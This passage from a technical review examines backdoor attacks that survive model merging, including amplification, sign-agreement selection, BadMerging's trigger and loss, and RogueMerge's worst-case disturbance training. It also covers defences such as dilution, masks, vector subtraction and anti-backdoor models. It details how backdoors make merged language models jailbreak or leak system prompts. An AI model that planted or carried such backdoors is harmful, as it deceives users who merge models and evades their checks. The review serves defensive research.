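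Because of the final carrier training, the attacker's published model also may not have a sparse task vector. Yuan and colleagues fine-tune with LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and generally changes every entry. The carrier task therefore changes weights that the thinning set to zero. A TIES merge ranks the sum of the backdoor and carrier changes, and nobody has measured how much of the backdoor lies in the top fifth.

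Removing the final training lowered the merged model's score by about 4 points on paraphrases, the carrier task, and by about 12 on question matching, which the attacker never trained on. Yuan and colleagues, however, say this training mainly helps the carrier task. Without a useful skill on top, the backdoor vector seems to disturb other contributors' skills more than the attacker's own.

### The Sparse Backdoor Vector

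Pawlak and colleagues select weights by a different rule in their Sparse Backdoor Vector, which they built for CLIP image classifiers. Their algorithm takes one poisoned model and several clean models trained on the same dataset with different random seeds. It subtracts each clean model from the poisoned one to get several backdoor vectors. It keeps a weight only if that weight has the same sign in all the vectors. It then adds the vectors together at the kept weights and sets the rest to zero.

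The criterion is therefore sign agreement among the attacker's own vectors, so the attacker can't use it to predict how the other models in the merge will affect the sign election.

Let $d$ be the poisoned model's change at some weight and $c_1, \dots, c_k$ the changes of the $k$ clean models at the same weight. The differences $d - c_1, \dots, d - c_k$ are all positive only if $d$ is larger than every clean change, and all negative only if it is smaller than every one. The algorithm therefore keeps the weights where the poisoned model's change falls outside the range of the clean changes, which is a sensible way to separate the effect of the poison from ordinary variation between runs.

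This test is not strict. If the poison had no effect on a weight, $d$ would be like the value from one more clean run, and it would be the largest or smallest of the $k+1$ values with probability $2/(k+1)$. Pawlak and colleagues use five clean models for their main results, so a third of such weights would pass by chance.

Selecting weights this way would give a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.55 by chance, under Gaussian assumptions and allowing for the sparsity that ordinary backdoor vectors already have. The measured values, 0.525 to 0.548, are close to that, so the higher sparsity is not evidence that the rule has isolated the backdoor.

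### Selection or enlargement?

Adding the vectors up also makes them larger. With five clean models, the sum at each kept weight is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{5} (d - c_t) = 5\,(d - \bar c),$$

which is five times the difference between the poisoned weight and the average clean one. Pawlak and colleagues compare this with a plain average of the backdoor vectors, which has no such factor, and with a version that keeps the same number of weights but chooses them at random. In merges of ten models that share a dataset, each with a coefficient of 0.1, the plain average succeeded 28% of the time on CIFAR100, the random version 36% and the sign-agreement version 97%.

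They conclude that sign consistency is the key to the attack, but the random version doesn't separate the effect of agreement from that of size. Where a poisoned model's weight lies outside the range of five clean runs, the difference is usually large. In the Gaussian calculation, the third of weights that pass by agreement holds 74% of the summed vector's squared length, compared with 33% for a random third and 82% for the largest third. Selecting by agreement is therefore mostly selecting by size.

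After the fivefold sum, the sign-agreement version moves about 3.7 times as far in the backdoor's direction as the plain average, and the random version about 1.7 times as far. Success rises so steeply with the size of the backdoor vector that these differences alone explain the order of the three success rates. A fair comparison would multiply the plain average by 3.7, but none of the published merges does this.

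The BadMerging attack's success rate on CIFAR100 rose with the number of clean models used, from 27% with one to 55%, 80%, 92% and 97% with two, three, four and five. This doesn't settle the question either, because each additional model both makes the selection stricter and increases the sum.

Either way, the construction should work well with trimming. If we take the cosine similarity of about 0.55 between clean task vectors as a rough guide to the variation between runs, the entries in the Sparse Backdoor Vector are about five times the size of a typical carrier change. Trimming to the largest 20% would then keep mostly backdoor entries and drop most of the carrier's changes, provided the attacker adds the vector at full strength to a clean model.

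### Its success under the plain sum and TIES

Pawlak and colleagues report results for the plain weighted sum and, in an appendix, for TIES. The table shows attack success rates for merges of one attacked model and nine clean ones, all trained on the same dataset.

| Attack and dataset | Plain sum, ordinary | Plain sum, Sparse Backdoor Vector | TIES, ordinary | TIES, Sparse Backdoor Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
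| BadNets, CIFAR100 | 0.2% | 12.2% | 0.2% | 18.1% |
| BadNets, ImageNet100 | 0.3% | 29.5% | 0.3% | 20.0% |
| BadMerging, CIFAR100 | 27.3% | 97.2% | 58.2% | 99.9% |
| BadMerging, ImageNet100 | 84.0% | 100% | 67.4% | 100% |

The Sparse Backdoor Vector beat the ordinary attack in all four rows under TIES, but it also did so under the plain sum, which does not filter weights. There is no consistent difference between the two merge methods. The BadNets figures have standard deviations of 9 to 12 points, so differences of 6 or 10 points between the columns mean little. The BadMerging rows are too close to 100% to show a difference.

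The merging coefficient mattered far more. When Pawlak and colleagues merged six models by plain sum, each with a coefficient of 0.2, the BadNets version reached 100% success on both datasets, whether or not the clean models shared the attacker's dataset. The ordinary BadNets attack stayed at about 2% or less. The merged model lost between 0.5 and 1.4 points of accuracy on ordinary images. In the ten-model merges above, where the coefficient was 0.1, the BadNets version reached 12 and 30%.

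The attack's success also depends on the model. In the ten-model merges with a larger version of CLIP, the BadMerging version reached 94% on ImageNet100 but only 32% on CIFAR100. Pawlak and colleagues leave open whether any of this carries over to language models.

### Amplification and the trimming cut

LoBAM, the attack by Yin and colleagues, enlarges the whole backdoor vector instead of selecting weights. This can affect both trimming and sign election in TIES.

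Suppose the carrier's changes have a standard deviation of 1 and TIES keeps the 20% that are largest in magnitude, which puts the threshold at 1.28. The backdoor adds 0.5 to each of a small number of weights, too few to move the threshold. In the sign election, an attacker's entry that survives trimming is compared with one surviving clean entry of the opposite sign.

| Multiplier | Backdoor change at each weight | Entries that pass the cut with the backdoor's sign | Chance that such an entry loses to one opposing clean entry |
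|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 22% | 44% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 37% |
| 4 | 2 | 76% | 22% |
| 6 | 3 | 96% | 9% |
| 8 | 4 | 99.7% | 2% |

At the backdoor's original size, trimming removes most of it, and what survives often loses the sign election. When the backdoor is scaled up by a factor of 8, almost every entry survives trimming and wins the election.

This case favours the attacker because the backdoor occupies only a few weights. LoBAM enlarges the difference at every weight, including the parts that come from ordinary variation between training runs, so the trimming threshold rises too. As with any backdoor spread over many weights, trimming still removes about the same share of it, and only the sign election gets easier to win.

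Yin and colleagues tested amplification by factors of 4 to 10. In TIES merges with five clean models, it raised success on the attacker's own task from 40–66% to 98–100%. Under the plain weighted sum, success rose from 40–57% to about 99%. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from offsetting the small coefficient, which both methods apply. The TIES results can't show how much comes from surviving the trimming or matching the elected sign.

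They also tried a cruder attack that multiplies all the weights of the poisoned model, and its success rate fell below 1% once the factor exceeded 2. They take this as evidence that an attacker has to enlarge the malicious part selectively. But their formula multiplies the base model's weights too, and a network with every weight doubled or tripled probably no longer works. The test is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who enlarges the whole task vector, carrier and backdoor together.

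### What amplification costs

Amplification can ruin the model that the attacker needs people to download. Yuan and colleagues measured this damage when they reimplemented LoBAM for language models. The table shows accuracy on the carrier task before merging, with some values calculated from the changes they report.

| Model | Clean specialist | LoBAM, factor 2 | LoBAM, factor 3.5 | Merge Hijacking, factor 2 |
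|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 81% | 6% | 0% | 81% |
| Qwen-7B | about 86% | 69% | 18% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 83% | 47% | 0% | 83% |

Judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is a yes-or-no task, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 6% suggests that the model no longer answers in the expected form. The damage depends heavily on the model. At a factor of 2, it was much smaller on Qwen-7B, where LoBAM still reached about 75% success after merging.

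Merge Hijacking also doubles its backdoor vector, yet its models matched the clean specialists before merging. This is probably because it trains the carrier task after enlarging the backdoor, which can repair the damage from the enlargement, while LoBAM publishes the model without further training.

This doesn't entirely prevent the merged model from losing performance. When Yuan and colleagues raised the factor in Merge Hijacking from 2 to 3, the merged model lost about 5 points on paraphrases, 15 on question matching and 10 on hate speech. The attack already succeeded 100% of the time at a factor of 2, so the increase didn't help under the plain sum. An attacker who wanted a larger margin against trimming would have to accept losses of this kind.

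Amplification also moves the model further from the base, which a user can measure without knowing the trigger. Yin and colleagues found that clean, fully retrained image models were about 62 units from the pre-trained weights. A LoBAM model was 57 units away at an amplification factor of 6, 102 at a factor of 10 and 158 at a factor of 15. Yin and colleagues limit the factor partly so that the attacker's model doesn't stand out.

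The comparison favours the attacker because the clean contributors in it retrained every weight. Clean LoRA models lay only 4 to 9 units away before any amplification, so in a merge with them, an attacker's model at 57 units would be roughly ten times as far out as the rest. The attack still succeeded almost every time when all the clean contributors used LoRA, but a simple check of distances should expose it there.

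### Attacks aimed at the sign election

To win the sign election, an attacker would have to predict where and how strongly clean models disagree with the backdoor, or make the backdoor's entries large enough to win regardless. Existing attacks rely on size, if they address the election at all. The Sparse Backdoor Vector comes closest in form to an attack on the election because it uses sign agreement, but it doesn't use other contributors' signs. LoBAM's enlarged entries should win the election more often, although Yin and colleagues enlarged them for another reason.

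*RogueMerge* and *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* describe attacks that train against simulated merges, aiming to survive whatever merge method the user picks. The second attack succeeds about as often under TIES and DARE as under the plain sum, but its training simulates general shifts in the weights, not a sign vote. No team whose attack appears here designed a backdoor specifically to win the TIES vote and then tested whether it did.

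## Can a backdoor survive without relying on large weights?

Trimming keeps a backdoor whose entries are among the largest. An attacker can also train a backdoor to keep working when its weights change, so that it matters less which entries a filter discards. BadMerging does this with image classifiers and RogueMerge with language models. Neither selects weights by size, and both succeeded in nearly every TIES merge described above. But this training could also make some entries large, so success alone doesn't show why the backdoors survived.

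### How BadMerging trains for every coefficient

CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and CLIP picks the class whose text description has the most similar features. In *BadMerging*, Zhang and colleagues merged models containing ordinary backdoors at different coefficients and plotted the features of pictures with the trigger. At a coefficient of 1, these features clustered tightly inside the attacker's target class. As the coefficient fell towards 0, they moved steadily back to where a clean model would place them, and the backdoor stopped working.

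The attack tries to keep this whole path inside the target class. At a coefficient of 0 the attacker's weights contribute nothing, so only the trigger can help. The attacker therefore adjusts a small patch, covering 1% of the picture, until it pushes the original pre-trained CLIP towards the target class. The attacker then fine-tunes a model on the carrier task and on pictures with this patch. To cover the coefficients in between, the training loss uses mixed features:

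$$F = p\,V_{\text{adv}}(x \oplus t) + (1-p)\,V_{\text{pre}}(x \oplus t).$$

Here $x \oplus t$ is a picture with the trigger, $V_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's image encoder and $V_{\text{pre}}$ is the original one. Each training step uses a new random $p$ between 0.1 and 1, and the loss is high if $F$ doesn't lead to the target class. Both encoders receive the same triggered picture. Li and colleagues describe the loss as blending clean and poisoned encoder outputs, not clean and poisoned pictures.

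Zhang and colleagues say that this loss is necessary because the boundary of the target class is non-linear, so a point between two points inside the class can fall outside it. Under their formula, this can't happen for straight mixtures. CLIP's score for a class is a weighted sum of the features, so the scores of $F$ are the same mixture of the two encoders' scores. If the target class scores highest at both ends, it also scores highest everywhere between them. The loss must help in other cases, such as pictures that the pre-trained encoder still classifies correctly despite the trigger, or merged models whose features don't lie on the straight line between the two encoders' features.

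Suppose the pre-trained encoder gives the true class a lead of 1 over the target class. The target class wins in the mixture only if the attacker's encoder gives it a lead of more than $(1-p)/p$. This threshold is 0 at $p = 1$, 2.3 at $p = 0.3$ and 9 at $p = 0.1$. Ordinary backdoor training requires only a lead above 0, while BadMerging's loss requires a much wider one.

A wide lead could also help a backdoor tolerate trimming. In the idealised calculation, trimming cut a spread backdoor's projection to 65%, so a coefficient of 0.3 acted like one of about 0.2, which is still within the range of $p$. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), which uses BadMerging as a test attack, gives that range as 0.2 to 1, which would put the trimmed backdoor at its lower edge. Trimming also adds noise that the loss doesn't simulate, so any tolerance of it is incidental. BadMerging was already unreliable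 at a coefficient of 0.1 in the ten-model merges by Pawlak and colleagues.

To isolate the effect of the loss, Zhang and colleagues kept the optimised trigger but replaced the mixed-feature loss with an ordinary one. Under the plain sum, the ordinary loss gave lower attack success on every version of CLIP they tried. The gap was wider for more capable models, and on the largest model the mixed-feature loss still gave about 90% attack success.

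### What the BadMerging trigger does without the attacker's weights

Zhang and colleagues also tested the patch on merges that left out the attacker's model. For a target class from CIFAR100, the patch succeeded 96.4% of the time under the plain sum and 98.3% under TIES, about as often as the complete attack. Filtering weights cannot remove this effect because these merges contain no malicious weights.

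The backdoor's survival depends on no model in the merge having learned CIFAR100. With a clean CIFAR100 model added, the same kind of trigger succeeded only 18% of the time under the plain sum and 52% under TIES, as reported earlier. The attacker's training therefore seems mainly to stop the carrier task from undoing the trigger.

The attacker's weights matter more when the target class belongs to another contributor's task. When the target was a class of car, the patch alone succeeded 61.1% of the time under the plain sum and 64.1% under TIES, compared with 96.3% and 90.3% for the complete attack. The attacker's weights added 35 points under the plain sum and 26 under TIES. TIES evidently preserved much of their effect, but perhaps not all of it.

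### A partial test on language models

In their 2025 test on language models, Yuan and colleagues couldn't get BadMerging to work even before merging. They attribute this to a loss function that doesn't suit decoders, which generate text one token at a time.

However, they tested only half of the method. They computed the mixed loss on the model's last hidden states, the internal features from which it predicts the next token, but used the fixed string "MG" instead of optimising the trigger, because they weren't considering users who don't merge the attacker's model. In the original design, the optimised trigger is meant to help at every small coefficient, not only at 0. On images, the loss without the optimised trigger also failed after merging.

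The failure before merging is harder to explain this way, because on images the loss alone reached 100% before merging. The attacker's model also scored only 54.6% on the carrier task, not much better than guessing, while a clean specialist scored about 81%, so the training itself had evidently gone wrong. One possible reason is that each CLIP class has a fixed text description as its target, while a decoder has to produce the right token at each step of an answer. No published work appears to have tested the complete method on a decoder.

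### RogueMerge trains against the worst small disturbance

In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues search for an attacker's task vector $\tau_a$ that solves

$$\min_{\tau_a}\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \delta} L\left(\theta_{\text{base}} + c\,\tau_a + \epsilon\right)\right].$$

The loss $L$ is high when the attack fails. The coefficient $c$ is a random draw from the range that users commonly choose, and $\epsilon$ is any change to the weights whose length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most $\delta$. The attacker repeats three steps:

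1. Draw a coefficient $c$ and build the scaled-down model $\theta_{\text{base}} + c\,\tau_a$.
2. Compute the gradient $g$, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the attack loss fastest, and move the weights by $\epsilon^* = \delta\, g/\|g\|$.
3. Update $\tau_a$ so that the attack works, and ordinary performance holds up, in the disturbed model.

The attacker also trains the model on its carrier task at full strength. Another loss term, unrelated to merging, makes the attack less sensitive to how prompts are worded.

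The attacker doesn't need to simulate a filter, because any merged model, including one made with TIES or DARE, fits the formula with $\epsilon = \theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_{\text{base}} - c\,\tau_a$. This difference includes the clean models' changes and everything the filter removed or enlarged.

That real disturbance may be much longer than $\delta$, which is 0.2 for backdoors, but most of it should do little harm. A small disturbance $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about $g \cdot \epsilon$. The worst disturbance of length $\delta$ raises it by $\delta\|g\|$, and one of length $\ell$ whose cosine similarity with $g$ is $\kappa$ raises it by $\kappa\,\ell\,\|g\|$. If $\kappa$ is 0.01, the disturbance needs a length of 20 to do as much harm as the worst one of length 0.2. This approximation becomes unreliable for large changes.

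Trimming also acts like a 35% lower coefficient plus a disturbance. In the Gaussian calculation, the trimmed vector is $0.65\,\tau_a$ plus a remainder at right angles to $\tau_a$, with about 0.48 times the length of $\tau_a$. A coefficient of 0.3 therefore becomes an effective coefficient of about 0.2, which is below the 0.25 to 0.4 that Zhang and colleagues tested under the plain sum. The averaging step in TIES may make up for this reduction where few other models have entries.

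Two comparisons support the argument about directions, although both used the plain sum. When Zhang and colleagues trained against random noise instead of the worst disturbance, they got poor results, with under 30% success on one of their attacks, because random directions rarely damage an attack much. They also tried two existing methods that make a fine-tuned model tolerant of small weight changes without scaling it down first. With these, success at getting answers to harmful requests was about 38 and 30 points lower. The backdoor therefore has to tolerate disturbances at the strength it will have after merging, not only in the attacker's own model.

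Backdoor success fell from 99.3% to 84.3% when the clean models came from a version of the base model with extra training on astronomy texts. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the base model, backdoor success was 73% on the carrier task and 88.7% on the others.

### The ablation under TIES

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the training for two attacks without a trigger and tested the results in TIES merges. In jailbreaking, the merged model answers harmful requests, and in system prompt extraction, it reveals the hidden instructions its operator gave it. All figures are attack success rates.

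| Attacker's training | Jailbreaking, similar requests | Jailbreaking, other requests | Extraction, similar prompts | Extraction, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2% | 36.3% | 7% | 9.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3% | 43% | 13% | 15% |
| With the worst-case disturbance | 57% | 64.7% | 69% | 80.5% |
| With varied prompts as well | 92% | 72.3% | 80% | 83.5% |

Adding the worst-case disturbance during training raised jailbreaking success on similar requests by 54 points under TIES and 38 points under the plain sum. For extraction, the gains were 56 and 53 points. Training against a general disturbance thus helped at least as much under TIES, even though the training never simulated its filter.

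The ablation has no backdoor results. In the closest comparison, a backdoor trained by ordinary fine-tuning had 0% success under TIES, while one trained with the complete method had at least 99%. The complete method adds both parts of the training at once, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from tolerance to disturbance.

It's also unclear how much TIES trimmed in these merges. Zhang and colleagues applied LoRA only to the four attention weight matrices in each layer. In Llama-3-8B, these hold about 1.3 billion of the 8 billion weights, or a sixth. Every other entry of each task vector is zero, so keeping the largest 20% of entries across the whole model would remove only zeros. Only the sign election and the average would then affect the attack. Trimming each tensor separately, as MergeKit probably does, would remove most of each matrix's entries, but Zhang and colleagues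 don't report what share they kept.

### What happens when the attacker's vector gets shorter

Zhang and colleagues say that their attack survives different merge algorithms because it follows "functional directions" and doesn't depend on the magnitude of the changes. One of their own defence experiments tests part of this claim. Norm clipping, in its usual form, shrinks any task vector longer than a limit $B$ until its length is $B$:

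$$\tau \;\to\; \tau \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{B}{\|\tau\|}\right).$$

It multiplies every entry by the same factor, so the direction doesn't change. The table gives attack success under the plain sum for four versions of RogueMerge. In prompt injection, the merged model obeys an instruction that someone has inserted into its input. Utility is the average performance of the merged model with the backdoor, relative to the base model.

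| Length limit | Backdoor | Utility with the backdoor | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | System prompt extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 132% | 49% | 69.8% | 78% |
| 1.5 | 80% | 130% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 67.7% |
| 1.0 | 40.5% | 123% | 44% | 40.3% | 68.3% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 112% | 36.7% | 29.5% | 66% |
| Clean merge, no limit | 0% | 123% | 33.7% | 14.5% | 7% |

Clipping shortens a weight change but keeps its direction. The backdoor disappeared at a clipping limit of 0.5, so it needs enough length as well as the right direction. At a limit of 1.0, it still worked on 40.5% of inputs, and utility was the same as in an unclipped clean merge.

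Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompt injection and system prompt extraction don't rely on large magnitudes. The evidence supports this for extraction, which fell by only 12 points and stayed far above the clean rate of 7%. The evidence is weak for prompt injection. A clean model already follows the inserted instruction about a third of the time, so the attack added only 15 points, and the tightest limit removed 12 of them.

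RogueMerge's training may itself favor a longer attacker vector. The bound $\delta$ doesn't depend on the vector's length, so the same disturbance is relatively smaller when the vector is longer. Training at small coefficients adds to this pressure, because a backdoor needs a longer vector to work at 0.25 than to work only at 1. RogueMerge may therefore gain some of its tolerance to disturbance by making the vector longer, so tolerance and large changes are not fully rival explanations.

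### Length is not concentration

A vector can be long without having any large entries. A vector with 100 entries of 0.1 and one with 10,000 entries of 0.01 both have a length of 1, and limiting their length to 0.5 halves every entry in both. But if the carrier task's changes are around 0.03, trimming removes far more of the second vector.

Norm clipping tests how much length the backdoor needs, but not how many entries share that length, because scaling a vector doesn't change the ranking of its entries. If the limits are plain lengths, as the formula assumes, the attacker's vector must be longer than 1.5, or the loosest limit would have had no effect. A vector of length 1.5 spread evenly over 1.3 billion attention weights changes each weight by only about 0.00004. Such a vector could be long enough for the backdoor to work without any large entries.

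Zhang and colleagues' results don't settle whether the RogueMerge backdoor is spread out like this. Zhang and colleagues needed a $\delta$ of 0.2 for backdoors and system prompt extraction but only 0.05 for jailbreaking, and they attribute the larger value to an attack that depends on "precise, sparse parameter activations". If that means a few weights with large changes, the backdoor would be concentrated, and trimming would leave it alone for the reason given in earlier sections. They report no measurement of sparsity to support this explanation.

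The missing measurement is the share of the attack that TIES discards. Someone with the RogueMerge code could extract its backdoor vector $b$, trim the attacker's full task vector and compute

$$\text{discarded share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{trimmed}} b_i^2}{\sum_i b_i^2}.$$

In the idealised Gaussian case with a weak backdoor, the discarded share would be well above the 35% of projection lost, because trimming chooses entries by their total size and the attack adds little to it. With a very small backdoor, the discarded share would be close to 80%, the share of all entries that are trimmed. If TIES discards this much and the attack still works, the backdoor doesn't need large entries. If it discards only a few percent, RogueMerge passes the filter in the same way as a concentrated backdoor, however the attacker trained it. The measurement would need several training runs, because $b$ also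 contains ordinary variation between runs, which could make a concentrated backdoor look spread out.

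## Can the person merging choose settings that remove the backdoor?

A user can trim more of each task vector under TIES or raise the drop rate under DARE. Harsh enough settings remove almost any backdoor because they leave little besides the base model. BadMerging's optimised patch is an exception because it already works on the pre-trained model. Harsh settings also remove the skills the user wanted, so they help only if the backdoor fails before those skills do.

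Suppose a setting leaves the same share $R$ of the projection of every change, useful or malicious. The skill works as long as $R \ge s$, and the backdoor works as long as $R \ge b$. The setting removes the backdoor and keeps the skill only if

$$s \le R < b.$$

If the skill needs 40% of its full strength to work and the backdoor needs 50%, a setting that leaves both at $R = 0.45$ keeps the skill and disables the backdoor. But if the attacker doubles the backdoor's strength, the fraction it needs, $b$, falls to 25%, and any setting that keeps the skill also keeps the backdoor. A concentrated backdoor is even harder to remove, because trimming leaves more of it than of the skill.

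The merging coefficient scales the backdoor and the useful skill together. Yuan and colleagues tested the Merge Hijacking attack in a merge of three models, varying the coefficient on the attacker's model. At low values the attack rarely succeeded, but the merged model's paraphrase performance was also close to guessing. At 0.2, the attack already had a high success rate. A user who wants the paraphrase skill therefore has little room to weaken the backdoor by lowering the coefficient.

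### Sweeping the share of weights that TIES and DARE reset

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of the filters' settings. Its attack, MergeBackdoor, spreads the backdoor over two or more published models that each behave normally alone, so it appears only when a user merges them. Attack success rates are at the level of random guessing before the merge and nearly 100% after it.

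The attacker trains the models together. For each batch, the attacker trains every model to answer correctly with and without the trigger. The attacker also builds a temporary merge, trains it to give the target answer when the trigger is present, and passes the resulting corrections back to the separate models.

Wang and colleagues then varied the share of weights that TIES and DARE reset to the base model's values. They tested three pairs of image classifiers, such as one for everyday objects merged with one for handwritten digits, and three pairs of BERT text classifiers. They also varied the balance between the two models and the overall scale of the merge. At every setting where the merged model kept its normal performance, the attack could also keep a high success rate.

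This summarizes many curves, and it would still be true if success fell from nearly 100% to 80% at a setting that barely hurt the model's performance. The sweeps also cover only the smaller models, not Llama-2-7B-chat or Mistral-7B. Wang and colleagues tested MergeBackdoor on those two under the plain average, the plain weighted sum, TIES and DARE, and report that it worked on both.

TrojanMerge, like MergeBackdoor, needs two altered models. A high DARE drop rate sharply cut TrojanMerge's harmful answers on Llama 3, but Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the merged model still worked. MergeBackdoor's tests measured both the attack's success and the model's performance, and they suggest that a drop rate high enough to break such an attack may also break the model. This is only a suggestion, because the two attacks and the models differ.

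### Merging with other models as a purifier

Merging looked like a defence before anyone had published an attack designed for it. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed averaging a suspect model with other models for the same task, so that the other models outweigh the backdoor. They trained five backdoored versions of a BERT classifier, each with a different kind of trigger, such as rare words, an inserted sentence or synonyms.

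On movie-review sentiment, averaging one backdoored model with one clean model left attack success rates between 35% and 66%, depending on the trigger. Averaging all five backdoored models with the clean one left rates between 4% and 48%. The table shows the success rate for this larger merge on four datasets, averaged over the five triggers. The last column shows how often the clean model alone gives the attacker's answer, which is the practical minimum for the success rate.

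| Dataset | Backdoored model alone | Plain average | TIES | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie-review sentiment | 95.0% | 23.1% | 22.8% | 18.4% |
| Offensive language | 96.8% | 50.5% | 47.2% | 42.4% |
| News topics | 91.0% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Question matching | 98.9% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 15.4% |

TIES beat the plain average by at most about three points, and did slightly worse on news topics. Nearly all of the protection came from diluting the backdoor, which plain averaging also does. When Arora and colleagues merged a backdoored movie-review model with clean models trained on other collections of reviews, TIES did worse than the plain average.

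The way TIES elects signs and averages entries may explain this. Models trained on the same data probably change many of the same weights, so TIES averages the attacker's entries with those of several other models. With different training data, more of the attacker's entries may be the only ones at their weights, and TIES keeps those without averaging them.

How well merging removed the backdoor also depended on the clean models used and on training time. The rare-word backdoor still succeeded 99.5% of the time after a merge with one clean model trained on IMDB film reviews, but 13.1% of the time after clean models trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews were added. When the backdoored model had trained for nine passes over its data and the clean model for only three, 67.3% of the attacks succeeded.

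Arora and colleagues require all the models to have the same architecture and do the same task. Ordinary merges already meet the first requirement, but the second rules out merges that combine mathematics with code.

None of the attacks they tested was designed to survive merging. Merging neutralised even RIPPLEs, which was designed to survive later fine-tuning. Dilution does not stop later attacks that target merging. When Yuan and colleagues increased the number of merged tasks from two to six, Merge Hijacking still succeeded 100% of the time, although the merged model's ordinary performance fell.

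### Masks that reset suspicious weights

TIES and DARE discard changes by size, sign or chance, but a defender can try to learn which ones to discard. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) describes a merge with two learned masks, one for weights useful across the tasks and one for weights that look harmful. The method resets suspicious weights to their pre-trained values. It lowered attack success rates by 2 to 10 percentage points compared with other merging methods.

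That gain is small compared with the initial rates. In one set of tests, two of six CLIP models carried backdoors, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on car models.

| | Success on digits | Success on cars | Average accuracy, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's models before merging | 98.6% | 99.6% | – |
| Plain average | 68.5% | 50.5% | 72.0% |
| TIES | 84.4% | 94.7% | 75.2% |

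The TIES merge was more accurate than the plain average, but the backdoors were also much more successful in it, so a user who picked the merge by accuracy would have picked the more dangerous one. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a spread backdoor keeps about 40% of its projection under TIES and 17% in a plain average when six models each keep 20% of their entries. A mask that lowered the backdoors' success rate by ten points in either merge would still leave them working on a large share of inputs.

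Another set of tests used TrojViT, a backdoor attack on individual vision transformers (a type of image model). TrojViT wasn't designed for merged models, so a merge's resistance to it is weak evidence that the merge would resist BadMerging or LoBAM.

### Subtracting a substitute backdoor vector

If merging adds a backdoor vector to the model, a user could try to subtract it. She doesn't have the attacker's vector, but Pawlak and colleagues propose making a substitute, on the theory that different triggers change a network in similar ways. The user trains one model on images with a simple trigger of her own, a white square, and another on the same images without it. She then subtracts the difference from the merged model:

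$$\Delta\theta' = \Delta\theta_m - \lambda\,(V_b - V_c),$$

where $\Delta\theta_m$ is the merged weight change, $V_b$ and $V_c$ are the task vectors of her backdoored and clean models, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the subtraction.

How well the subtraction works depends on how similar the two backdoor vectors are. Suppose they have equal length and cosine similarity $c$, and the merge scaled the attacker's vector by 0.3. With $\lambda = 2$, the projection left on the attacker's vector is $0.3 - 2c$ times that vector's original length. A similarity of 0.15 would cancel the backdoor, and 0.05 would leave two thirds of it. In both cases the subtraction moves the model nearly seven times as far as the attacker's scaled vector did. Part of that movement is ordinary variation between two training runs, unrelated to any trigger.

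*From Parameters to Feature Space* tested this subtraction with $\lambda = 2$, chosen by tuning, against attacks built to survive merging. Against BadMerging, it lowered the attack's success rate from 98.4% to 64.2%, but also lowered average accuracy on ordinary images from 63.6% to 42.9%. Against LoBAM, it lowered the success rate to 8.6%, and accuracy again fell by about 20 points. On a larger CLIP model, BadMerging's success rate rose from 85.0% to 90.3%.

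These figures come from a team promoting a rival defence, but the loss of accuracy was large enough in both attacks that a user would notice it immediately.

### Training an anti-backdoor model

The rival defence, Linear Feature Path Minimization, trains one extra model and merges it in. It acts on the features a model computes from an image, not directly on the model's weights. The defender needs ordinary images but doesn't need to know the trigger, the target class or which contributor is malicious. *From Parameters to Feature Space* used 10,000 images from ImageNet.

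1. Divide the merged model's features into a part that identifies the correct class and a part that doesn't.
2. Learn a small addition to the input that disturbs mostly the second part, and does so in the same direction for every image, as a trigger would.
3. Train an anti-backdoor model to classify the disturbed images correctly. The training loss uses mixtures of this model's features and the backdoored model's, much as BadMerging mixes the features of the attacker's model and the pre-trained one.
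4. Merge the anti-backdoor model with the backdoored one.

Mixing two models' features approximates a real merge only if merging their weights roughly averages their features. In the paper's measurements after training, this held only when the anti-backdoor model's share of the final merge was about 0.6 or more. For BadMerging the share was 0.5, so the theory doesn't fully explain why the defence worked there.

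The following results are for merges by plain weighted sum, with one attacked model in six. Each cell gives the attack success rate on the target task (a class of car), then the average accuracy on ordinary images.

| Attack | No defence | Subtraction | Anti-backdoor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging | 98.4% / 63.6% | 64.2% / 42.9% | 0.5% / 58.7% |
| LoBAM | 86.1% / 58.4% | 8.6% / 38.8% | 3.8% / 54.5% |
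| Attack adapted to this defence | 100.0% / 62.7% | 80.1% / 44.0% | 2.4% / 57.1% |
| BadMerging, larger CLIP | 85.0% / 65.0% | 90.3% / 58.7% | 0.9% / 61.9% |

The anti-backdoor model nearly eliminated attacks designed to survive merging. It lowered BadMerging's success rate well below 79%, which no weight filter could do, because the trigger achieved 79% even on a clean car model with none of the attacker's weights.

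The defence's results against the adapted attack are less reassuring than they look, because the same team designed both the defence and the attack. An independent attacker might find a stronger attack.

This defence is also one of the few tried on merges made with a filter. The table shows its effect on BadMerging under different merge algorithms.

| Merge algorithm | Success before | Success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
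|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 96.4% | 0.9% | 58.3% | 55.6% |
| TIES | 99.7% | 1.1% | 59.4% | 56.5% |
| DELLA | 99.8% | 1.2% | 62.0% | 57.4% |

Losses on single tasks can be larger than the average loss. Accuracy on traffic signs fell from 46.9% to 35.4% after the TIES merge and from 58.7% to 38.0% after the DELLA merge. A user who cared mainly about traffic signs might not accept these losses.

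The tests cover only CLIP image models and don't include DARE. The method relies on a fixed set of classes with a simple linear scoring step, which text-generating models don't have, so applying it to them would take more than a change of settings.

### Fine-tuning and pruning after the merge

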